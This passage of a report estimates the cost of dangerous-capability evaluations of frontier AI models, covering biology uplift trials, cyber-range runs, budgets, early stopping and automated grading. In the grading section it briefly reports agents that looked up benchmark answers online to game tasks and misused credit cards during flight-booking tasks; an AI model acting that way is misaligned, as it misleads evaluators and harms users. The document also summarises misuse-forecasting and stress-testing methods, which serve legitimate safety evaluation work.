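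*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study done entirely on computers. Researchers from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, worked with SecureBio to give 57 novices biology questions and coding problems from eight sets of tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, which is about three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, is a ratio of odds.

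Ten of the participants, from backgrounds such as English and film, answered most of the questions. Each switched between working with AI and without it, which lets a trial use fewer people because it compares them with themselves. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one long coding task each. On the longest of these, a virology task, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers suspect that AI gave no advantage there because they had given participants the key scientific paper.

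The models often did better alone than the novices using them. On those task sets, an evaluator could learn what a model can do without recruiting anyone, but would still need participants to learn how much of that ability a novice can use.

| Study | People | Participant-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | 153 | 23,868 scheduled | $1.9 million (reported) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | up to 1,236 | up to $99,000 (calculated) |
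| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | 240 to 480 | $19,000 to $38,000 (calculated) |

The calculated costs use Active Site's average of $80 per participant-hour. The computer study's hours are its time limits multiplied by the number of tasks and the number of participants per task. The Los Alamos pilot's hours assume eight-hour days and one or two full attempts per person. Both costs are rough estimates. The $80 includes a laboratory, which the computer study didn't need, but small studies also spread their design costs over fewer hours.

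The computer study used about a twentieth as many hours as the laboratory trial and found a large effect, while the laboratory trial found no clear effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two results and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. An evaluator who ran only the computer study could easily overestimate what a novice would achieve in the laboratory.

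Developers' own trials are usually small and assess written plans instead of laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier uplift studies with only 8 to 10 participants. They also note that Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, so a cheap trial can affect a release.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on their plans with AI and 0.37 without it, though none of the plans was fully workable. Assuming 16 hours of work per participant and a rate of $100 to $250 an hour, the participants' time would have cost $53,000 to $132,000. A written plan takes days to produce, so this kind of trial can fit between the end of training and a release. However, graders have to judge whether a plan would work without seeing anyone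 try it.

### What has changed since the summer of 2025?

The September 2026 review still relied on the Active Site trial for its evidence on laboratory work by novices. Active Site wants to repeat the study and include people with more training, such as PhD students.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, went back to the trial's records instead of recruiting new participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes their analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, including on which DNA fragments to use and how to assemble them. A 2026 model got both right. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of what held the novices back, and the 2025 result may understate how much current models would help.

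Giving the prompts from an old trial to a new model is cheap. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day each, or about 65,000 over the whole trial. At 2,000 input and 2,000 output tokens per prompt, running them all through GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $6,300 at its November list price. Having an expert spend five minutes on each of 5% of the answers would take about 270 hours and cost $27,000 at $100 an hour. But participants asked those questions after reading the old model's advice. Better advice would have led to different questions, and the transcripts can't show whether participants would then have succeeded.

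### What drives cost and delay?

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials). The interviewees had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025, in fields from biology to education. They gave no budgets, and only one worked for an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence about what makes trials difficult than about what developers spend.

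Recruitment came up repeatedly. One researcher who wanted to study lawyers used law students because lawyers' time cost too much. Security researchers are most interested in attackers, but they cannot recruit them at any price, so they have to use students or professionals instead.

The number of participants is a poor guide to cost on its own. The studies mentioned in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If 5,000 people each spent an hour on a task, they would work about a fifth as many hours in total as Active Site's 153 participants did. Laboratory trials are expensive mainly because each participant has to stay for weeks.

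Testing a new model also requires new participants, because people who have already done a task can't do it again as beginners. An evaluator can rerun a set of questions overnight. One interviewee said reviewers asked why a study hadn't tried other models, which would have required recruiting another group.

Rigorous studies of long tasks can take months or years from design to completion, and a model may change in the meantime. One team noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. If everyone in the AI group gets the update at once, the comparison with the internet group is still fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available throughout the study, which requires computing power and some engineering time.

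Training participants to use AI also costs money. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before the trial, which comes to about $49,000 at $80 an hour. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. More training would probably show more of what the models can do, but it would also make the participants less like ordinary beginners.

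Some of the proposed savings suit trials of dangerous capabilities better than others. Organisations could share tested tasks instead of each designing its own, and AI agents could try out a protocol before any people do. Active Site's overestimates for two of its three core tasks show how useful a better pilot might be, although an AI agent would be little help in predicting how often beginners fail with a pipette. Researchers could also study staged product launches, in which some customers get a model earlier than others. That works for measuring office productivity, but not progress towards a weapon.

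### Is the main barrier talent or money?

Righetti argues that there aren't more trials because too few people can run them. The $1.9 million is comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, and several AI companies could share it. It is harder to find a team that can design laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, recruit 153 people and keep them working for eight weeks, and he thinks people who are good at operations are especially scarce. He was also encouraging readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

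The interviews give him some support. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and by the later rounds interviewees mostly suggested names already on the list. A field that small can't run many large trials at once, whatever its budget. The next team can copy the methods that the Active Site team had to work out, which should make the next trial shorter but not much cheaper.

Cost becomes a bigger obstacle when a trial has to detect smaller effects. The $7.9 million calculated for a trial that can detect a doubling is more than the AI Safety Fund gave all 11 of its grantees combined in December 2025. An AI company could afford such a trial, but most nonprofits and academic groups could not.

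The argument is harder to make for trials with teams of experts, which are relevant to the more severe thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for a model that enables an expert to develop a new threat. Righetti accepts that these trials would be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight because the results could themselves be dangerous.

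A team of three biologists would cost roughly $75,000. This estimate assumes that each biologist is paid $100 an hour and works the same 156 hours as Active Site's novices. It also assumes that the laboratory, staff and materials cost $60 per participant-hour, which is Active Site's $80 less the assumed $20 in pay. Each team counts as a single result because its members succeed or fail together.

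| Success without AI | Success with AI | Teams | Experts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 78 | 234 | $5.8 million |
| 12% | 27% | 210 | 630 | $15.7 million |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 634 | 1,902 | $47.5 million |

Even the smallest of these trials needs 234 experts for eight weeks of half-days, about four times as many as the 57 virologists who helped to build the Virology Capabilities Test. Higher pay would attract some experts, but at $250 an hour the trial would cost $11.3 million, and the organisers would still have to find people whose employers could spare them.

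Righetti's argument therefore holds best for repeating the novice trial at its original size, where the budget is modest and the scarce resource is an experienced team to run it. In a trial with expert teams, the participants are scarce too, which raises the price. A developer that wants laboratory evidence about experts would probably have to watch a few teams closely and accept that it could detect only a very large effect.

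## What does it cost to assess one new model, all told?

A full assessment of one frontier model probably costs about $0.9 million, or $1.6 million if it includes a share of the cost of a laboratory trial. Repeating existing tests costs closer to $50,000. These totals come from the component prices above.

In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, nine models each attempted 341 tasks at a total cost of $125,606, or about $41 per run. Failed runs averaged $57 and successful ones $28. Mathematics is only a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, but these were long agentic tasks, with runs averaging about 340 turns on problems that no model solved.

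The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from an AI policy nonprofit, gives staffing levels and a day rate of $3,000 for outside experts, or $375 an hour for an eight-hour day.

### The assumptions

In the table, "reported" values come from an organisation's published figures, "estimated" values come from a third party or are calculated from published prices, and "assumed" values are judgements.

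| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All budgets** | | | | |
| Staff pay per hour | $143 | $200 | $252 | Reported (METR) |
| Runs per task in each setting | 5 | 5 | 5 | Reported (AISI) |
| Cost per agentic run | $10 | $20 | $41 | Low and high reported (AISI, *AutoformBench*); middle assumed |
| **Quick repeat** | | | | |
| Agentic tasks | 96 | 96 | 96 | Reported (AISI) |
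| Settings | 1 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Cyber ranges and question sets | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | Estimated |
| Staff hours | 80 | 160 | 320 | Assumed |
| **Full assessment** | | | | |
| Agentic tasks | 324 | 324 | 324 | Reported (AISI and METR combined) |
| Settings, including trial scaffolds | 1 | 3 | 6 | Assumed |
| Cyber ranges, question sets and GPU time | $4,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 | Estimated |
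| Staff hours | 500 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Assumed; high estimated (The Future Society) |
| Expert hours | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | Assumed |
| Expert pay per hour | $100 | $200 | $375 | Low reported (METR); middle assumed; high estimated (The Future Society) |
| Security staff, per model | $29,000 | $80,000 | $252,000 | Estimated |
| Cost of building the tests | $1 million | $3 million | $6 million | Estimated |
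| Models that share the tests | 30 | 10 | 3 | Assumed |
| **Human trial** | | | | |
| Cost of the trial | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $7.9 million | Reported (Active Site); high estimated |
| Models that share the trial | 10 | 3 | 1 | Assumed |

The cost of building the tests is the least certain estimate. The low estimate covers one biology benchmark, priced the same as the Virology Capabilities Test, a cyber range built by one person, METR's human baselines and 2,000 hours of task writing. The high estimate adds LAB-Bench, a larger team to build the range and 20 unpublished software flaws at $100,000 each.

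In the middle case, the full assessment includes 4,860 agentic runs. If software flags 5% of them and two people each spend an hour on every flagged run, review takes 486 hours, about a third of the staff hours.

The cost of the quick repeat excludes test construction and security, because the evaluator has already paid for both. It is therefore the added cost of assessing one more model, and an organisation starting from nothing would spend more.

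### Three budgets

| Item (middle values) | Quick repeat | Full assessment | Full assessment with trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $15,000 | $112,000 | $112,000 |
| Staff | $32,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Outside experts | – | $128,000 | $128,000 |
| Security staff | – | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Share of building the tests | – | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of the human trial | – | – | $633,000 |
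| **Total** | **$47,000** | **$920,000** | **$1.55 million** |
| Total with all low values | $19,000 | $186,000 | $376,000 |
| Total with all high values | $128,000 | $3.8 million | $11.7 million |

The pay figures exclude benefits and office costs, so the true totals are somewhat higher. The computing figures use list prices, which may overstate what a developer pays to test its own model.

We can check the computing cost of the quick repeat against the cost of running general benchmarks. *AutoformBench* cost about $14,000 per model on average, close to the $15,000 in the table. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing earth science, cost $2,500 to $3,300 for each of the three most expensive models. Short public tests cost even less. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that GPT-4.5, an expensive model at the time, would cost $197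 to run on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and $81 on a set of graduate-level science questions. An evaluator who repeated only short tests like these would spend nearly all of the budget on staff.

The highest totals are unlikely, because they require every assumption to be unfavourable at once. If the assumptions vary independently, a full assessment without a trial would cost about $0.5 million to $1.8 million. This range combines the separate effects of the assumptions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

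### Which assumptions matter most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at their middle values, starting from the full assessment at $920,000.

| Assumption | Change | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models that share the tests | 30 to 3 | $720,000 to $1.62 million |
| Cost of building the tests | $1 million to $6 million | $720,000 to $1.22 million |
| Staff hours | 500 to 2,500 | $720,000 to $1.12 million |
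| Security staff, per model | $29,000 to $252,000 | $869,000 to $1.09 million |
| Expert hours | 320 to 1,280 | $856,000 to $1.05 million |
| Expert pay per hour | $100 to $375 | $856,000 to $1.03 million |
| Staff pay per hour | $143 to $252 | $835,000 to $998,000 |
| Settings | 1 to 6 | $855,000 to $1.02 million |
| Cost per agentic run | $10 to $41 | $872,000 to $1.02 million |

The cost per model depends most on how many models share the tests. If every test saturated after a single model, the whole $3 million spent on building the tests would count toward that model's assessment, bringing its cost to $3.6 million. Going from 10 models to 30 saves only $200,000 per model, because each model's share of the building cost is already down to $300,000 at 10.

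The human trial affects the total more than any of these assumptions. The full assessment costs $1.1 million per model if a $1.9 million trial covers ten models, and $2.8 million if it covers only one. A trial large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success would raise the single-model figure to $8.8 million. A trial of written plans, like Anthropic's, would add only about $50,000 to $130,000 for the participants' time.

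### When does computing overtake staff?

In the middle case, a full assessment costs $508,000 for people (employees, outside experts and security staff) and $112,000 for computing. If the number of runs stays the same, computing becomes the largest item when the average run costs about $101, five times the middle-case figure.

Longer tasks could raise the cost that far. The table converts a higher cost per run into a longer task using exponents from 0.7 to 1.5, the range discussed earlier.

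| Staff hours | Cost per run at which computing overtakes staff | Increase in average task length |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $60 | 2 to 5 times |
| 1,500 | $101 | 3 to 10 times |
| 2,500 | $143 | 4 to 17 times |

Some tests, including the Zero Energy cyber range, are already past this point. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run there cost $168. If all 4,860 agentic runs cost that much, computing would come to about $830,000. Evaluators don't pay that much today because most of their tasks are much shorter than a cyber range.

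The quick repeat is closer to the point where computing costs as much as staff, which it would reach at about $56 per run. A failed run in *AutoformBench* cost almost exactly that much, so an evaluator who repeats hard tasks on a model that fails most of them may already have reached that point.

If computing costs doubled every 4.7 months and staff costs rose by 50% a year, the rates used earlier, computing would cost more than staff in the full assessment after about 13 months. With a doubling time of three months, this would take about eight months. Both estimates assume that evaluators keep replacing their tasks with ones at the limit of what models can do.

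If the staff hours spent reviewing runs grew as fast as token use, computing costs might never overtake staff costs, so whether they do depends on software taking over much of the review.

### How do these totals compare with published estimates?

Only one published estimate separates testing from other compliance costs. It comes from The Future Society's December 2023 memo on a draft of the EU AI Act, written long before the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. The memo put internal evaluations at €362,500 to €644,042 per model and external evaluations at €101,162 to €410,201, depending on how much computing was used to train the model. The total is about $0.5 million to $1.1 million at the memo's exchange rate. The $920,000 calculated here falls within that range.

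The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates cover different things. The Future Society counted five extra employees for three months or more, on top of the developer's existing red-teaming. It also counted an external evaluation, with 10 expert-days a month for one to three months, a flat fee of €30,000, the developer's staff time and an allowance for possibly having to repeat a failed evaluation. It had no separate line for computing, building tests or human trials. Removing computing and test construction from the $920,000 budget leaves $508,000, which is at the bottom of The Future Society's range. The high values for staff hours and expert pay also come from the memo, although the middle values do not.

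The final EU code is no more specific, saying only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Germany's statistical office has estimated that compliance costs about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but its estimate is for "high-risk" AI systems, a different legal category from general-purpose models.

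Official figures for California's SB 53 cover the government's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), expected the state's Department of Justice to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. It gave no figure for developers' testing. The bill then required independent audits from 2030, but legislators had removed that requirement by September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a separately proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, a figure for running a regulator rather than assessing a model.

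Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models how many hours a developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The first year would cost between $60,000 and $283,000 at the hourly rates in a California impact assessment, which are $56 for a mix of office staff and $101 for lawyers.

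These hours are a poor check on the cost of testing. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an itemised estimate written by Claude, allows 300 to 400 hours in the first year for arranging an audit but has no item for running tests. Its stated total for later years, 1,200 to 1,600 hours, is also wrong, because the items add up to only 800 to 1,115. Rinehart's upper figure for later years is also 1,600 hours. Both estimates assume annual audits, which New York later dropped, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

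Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes them as checks on whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework. An auditor could do that largely by reading records and interviewing staff, without running a model. There appears to be no official estimate of what these audits will cost.

The estimate for a proposed federal reporting rule was small because it covered only paperwork. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the US Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or 333 hours each if 15 had to report. Industry groups called that far too low. Even if the true figure were three times as high, at about 1,000 hours per company, it would be less than the staff time in the middle budget for one full assessment.

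### Small for a developer, large for a nonprofit

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. The computing for a full assessment, also at list prices, costs as much as one day's use by 47 such researchers, and the computing for a quick repeat costs as much as about six days' use by one researcher.

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm. That figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as research. It works out to about $2.9 million an hour, or the cost of a full assessment every 19 minutes (every 32 minutes if a share of a trial's cost is included). OpenAI's costs for 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Twenty full assessments would cost about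 0.05% of that.

Training is a closer comparison, because both are costs of producing a particular model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for each frontier training programme in 2026. A full assessment would add 0.3% to the cost of a $300 million programme, or 0.5% with the trial. The Future Society found that all compliance costs, including paperwork, were 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. But it counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models, so the percentages would be higher as a share of the cost of one training run.

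A developer also has more to lose from a slow assessment than from an expensive one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. If holding back a new model cost 1% of revenue, each day of delay would cost about $900,000, which is about as much as the full assessment.

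A nonprofit has no such revenue. The AI Safety Fund's average grant in December 2025 was about $455,000, which would pay for half of one full assessment, or for nine or ten quick repeats, but only if someone else had already built the tests.

Small evaluators also pay more per model. The middle budget spreads $3 million of tests and $800,000 a year of security staff across ten models. If a nonprofit had the same costs but tested only three models before the tests saturated, each assessment would cost $1.8 million instead of $920,000. All three would cost $5.4 million, roughly as much as the AI Safety Fund gave all 11 of its grantees.

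Computing alone can be too expensive for some groups. Gundlach and colleagues found that the overall cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars. The researchers argue that such costs put independent benchmarking out of reach for many academic groups and have helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis take over the work. Repeating *AutoformBench* on all nine models would cost a university laboratory about $126,000, not including pay for anyone to read the results.

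## How much can be saved without missing a danger?

Running fewer tests saves only a modest share of the cost of a full assessment. In the middle budget, the 4,860 agentic runs cost about $97,000 in computing, and reviewing the suspicious ones costs another $97,000 in staff time. Together, these are about a fifth of the $920,000 total, so cutting the runs by 70% would save about $136,000, or 15% of the total. The saving grows as runs become more expensive, but the evaluator loses whatever the skipped runs would have shown.

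### Shortening a test

Question sets can be much shorter because many of their questions give the same information about how models compare. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford University, by up to 200 times with little change in the order of the models. Every model takes a small version first, and only the better ones go on to more detailed rounds, because few people need to know whether a weak model ranks 25th or 40th. Hugging Face puts the usual reduction at 100 to 200 times.

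Evaluators can also predict some benchmark scores from others instead of running every benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores on five of the benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points, or 4.6 points when only cheap benchmarks were used. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

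Agent benchmarks can be made only about 2 to 3.5 times smaller. They have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and barely changed the agents' rankings. The smaller benchmarks predicted actual scores much less reliably, especially for unfamiliar scaffolds.

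The method works because a task's value for ranking is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that solve it. This value is highest when half the agents solve the task and zero when none do. In Ndzomga's tests, using only the hardest tasks produced poor rankings.

An evaluator looking for danger needs those hard tasks, because the first model to solve one may have crossed a threshold. Suppose a new model can carry out a serious attack on 3 of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks. A filter based on past success rates would drop all three if no earlier model had solved them, and a random third of the tasks would miss all three 29% of the time. Even with all three missing, the model's rank might be correct. Ndzomga therefore advises against the method when absolute claims about capability are needed.

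Predictions also get worse for stronger models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways to predict a new model's score from 50 questions, across 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the old ones, a simple method that used the old models' results cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the 50 answers. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods did no better than the plain average, but one kept a modest advantage.

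Tests in which a model trains other models can hardly be shortened. Hugging Face found no general way to do it without narrowing what the tests measure. For example, one version of PaperBench halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 by not running the code, so it can't show whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

### Stopping early

Instead of removing tasks in advance, an evaluator can stop repeating them once the results are clear. AISI has released a free tool for this called optstop, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes in detail. It works as follows:

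1. The evaluator sets a maximum number of runs and a target precision, and puts the tasks in random order.
2. As results arrive, optstop estimates the success rate for each task and for the whole group of tasks. Each estimate comes with a credible interval, a range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability.
3. Under the first stopping rule, it stops when the interval is narrow enough. The usual target is 5 percentage points from end to end.
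4. Under the second rule, it stops when the interval is no longer getting narrower. To check this, it fits a line to the most recent widths and looks for a slope close to zero.
5. If neither rule applies, the runs continue to the planned maximum.

A string of failures can produce a narrow interval around zero even if the model would occasionally succeed. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the real interval has to be narrower than 1 percentage point before the runs stop. The second rule also becomes five times stricter.

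In nine tests, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned runs and changed the average score by only 0.6 points out of 100. For pass/fail scoring, which most cyber tasks use, the savings were 59% to 84%. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations with fewer planned runs may save a smaller share, though skipping even a few long runs can save a lot of money.

These results are weak evidence about dangerous capability tests, because they come from public benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and WritingBench, not long agentic tasks. The safeguard was never triggered, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a true success rate of about 0.65%, where it extended testing from 120 runs to 910. The main experiment also didn't test the second stopping rule at its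 normal settings.

A more basic problem is that optstop can stop testing a whole group of tasks once it has estimated their average score precisely enough. One test ended after 54 runs on a benchmark with 200 tasks, so at least 146 tasks were never tried. Skipping them does little harm to the average, but one of them could be the dangerous one. The safeguard doesn't apply to a group with an average of 50%, even if the model almost never solves the hardest tasks in it. Pilditch recommends grouping tasks by anything likely to affect performance, such as difficulty. For a dangerous capability test, the hardest tasks should have their own group, and every task should get a minimum number of runs.

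Simpler stopping rules are riskier. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the manual for its Inspect software, says a common use of early stopping is to skip a question's remaining repeats once the model has consistently got it right or wrong. But a model with a 10% chance of success on each run is more likely than not to fail all five of AISI's usual runs. Inspect records which runs were skipped, so a reviewer can at least see where a success might have been missed.

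AISI suggests trying optstop on finished evaluations first, then running it during a full evaluation to record what it would have skipped, and only then letting it stop runs. An evaluator could use the first two stages to check whether optstop would have missed any rare successes.

### The price of seeing a rare success

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that n runs all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so an evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The table gives the calculated cost for a single task at AISI's March average of $10 per run and at Zero Energy's $168.

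| True success rate | Runs needed | At $10 per run | At $168 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 | $4,900 |
| 5% | 59 | $590 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 299 | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $30,000 | $503,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too low, because $168 is the median for successful runs and failed runs often use their whole budget. Time is also a constraint, because 299 runs of 15.4 hours each would take 16 days with 12 running at once. Making 299 runs of each of the 96 narrow tasks at $10 a run would cost $287,000, or 60 times as much as five runs of each.

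Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. At $168 per run, an attacker would spend $16,800 on average for one success, about a third of what the evaluator spends to be 95% sure of seeing one. Evaluators can more easily justify many repeats when the task is to find a flaw in a copy of a program, where an attacker can fail 99 times in private, than when it is to attack a live network, where the first attempt may alert the defenders.

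Testing an attack in stages can be much cheaper. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has a 32% chance of completing each, so it completes the whole attack about 1% of the time. An evaluator who starts the model at the beginning of each stage and makes ten runs per stage has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one success at every stage. If each stage costs a quarter as much as a full run, the 40 runs cost about $1,700 instead of $50,000.

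Passing each stage separately shows that the model can do every part of the attack, but not that it can do them in sequence. An early mistake might ruin a later stage. Overlooking this would make the model look too dangerous, which would lead to more testing. It would be a more serious error to clear the model because it failed one stage ten times. A model with a 5% chance of passing that stage would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

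### Screening with cheap tests

Screening means giving every model a cheap set of tests and continuing only if the results suggest a possible danger. In the middle budget, the computing, staff and outside experts for a full assessment cost $540,000. The other $380,000 is for tests and security that the evaluator has to pay for anyway. If a $47,000 quick repeat cleared half of all models, the average added cost per model would fall from $540,000 to $317,000, a bigger saving than cutting 70% of the agentic runs.

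A screening test is useful only if a low score is convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra worked as a screen should, because they led to more testing and tighter controls. But frontier models often score too high on short tests for the results to rule out a danger. In Irregular's assessment, Astra scored 100% on short challenges in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. Most of the savings from screening will therefore come from smaller or older models.

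The most dangerous mistake is to clear a model that would have succeeded with more tokens, since some models succeed only late in a long run. McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed budgets increasingly understate what newer models can do, so a screen that worked for last year's models may wrongly clear this year's. A small budget is sometimes enough. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a testing exercise in which a much larger token budget barely helped one model on the Cybench tasks. But an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new model will behave the same way. Running a few hard tasks with the full budget would make the screen more expensive but much safer.

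Finding one version of a model safe doesn't show that the next version is safe. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, describes a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had finished it.

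### Forecasting expensive results from cheap runs

Evaluators can learn how well a model would have done on a smaller budget by ignoring everything after a certain point in its finished runs. *Beyond Success Rate* did this for two kinds of security work. Success rose with spending on Cybench, where agents attack. But on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models. A forecast based on one kind of task could therefore be badly wrong for another.

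It is harder to forecast a model's score at a larger budget than anyone has tried. Suppose a model scores 20% with 5 million tokens and 25% with 10 million. If each further doubling also added 5 points, it would score 35% with 40 million. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar slope to judge whether a model is still improving at the token limit. The slope is a good guide to whether a larger test is worth paying for, but it can't reliably replace that test.

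The method can fail completely when a test counts only complete success. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a forecast based on finished attacks at 10 or 20 million tokens would have been zero successes at any budget. Counting how many of the 32 steps a model completed would have given some warning.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method for predicting harmful answers to single requests. The researchers wrote many requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even if the model refuses every time in a small test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

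One study used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. Its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But its forecasts of the most effective request's success rate were too low 34% of the time, and such underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method also assumes that real users' requests resemble the test requests, but a determined attacker's may not.

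*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that estimates the risk of each request more efficiently and uses the results to forecast the risks of new requests. Both methods suit short answers better than long attacks. Most of Jones and colleagues' tests calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. For a cyberattack with thousands of steps, the evaluator would have to estimate the probability by running the attack many times, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

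### Automated grading

Most cyber tasks need no judgement to grade, because the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Written plans and long transcripts require judgement, but a second model can read them for far less than an expert would charge. In the earlier example of a 1,000-run test, using software to pick out the suspicious runs cut the cost of human review by 80%.

Automated reading is good at finding scores that are too high. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) used models to help inspect the records of agents' work, and found some agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task and others misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

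In a dangerous capability test, the worse grading error is marking a real success as a failure. If people check only suspicious successes, they will miss this error. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt point to evidence that models used as graders are biased towards models similar to themselves, so a grader could underrate an unfamiliar but workable approach.

People should therefore check a random sample of failures as well, but a small sample can easily miss grading errors. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 runs as failures and 10 of them were really successes. A random check of 50 runs would miss all 10 about 60% of the time. Checking about 260 would reduce that to 5% and cost about $26,000, at half an hour per run and $200 an hour. Reviewers could save time by starting with the failures that got furthest.

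McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to judge whether three answers in a row meant the same thing, and ended the run if they did. This saves tokens when the tested model is stuck, but a wrong judgement would end a run that might still have succeeded.

### Sharing results

Evaluators often pay for the same runs more than once because they publish only a final score. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. It recommends Every Eval Ever, a common format for results, which comes with software that converts records from Inspect and other evaluation tools. If three organisations each planned to spend $112,000 on computing to test the same model, sharing one set of runs would save $224,000.

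Kapoor and Stroebl published all their agents' records, which has already saved other researchers money. Ndzomga's study of shorter benchmarks used the published results of 242 HAL runs instead of paying to repeat the runs. Those runs cost $46,000 in total, which Hugging Face wrongly describes as the cost of an independent reproduction of HAL. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts a model's scores from incomplete collections of earlier models' answers, even when the models answered different questions.

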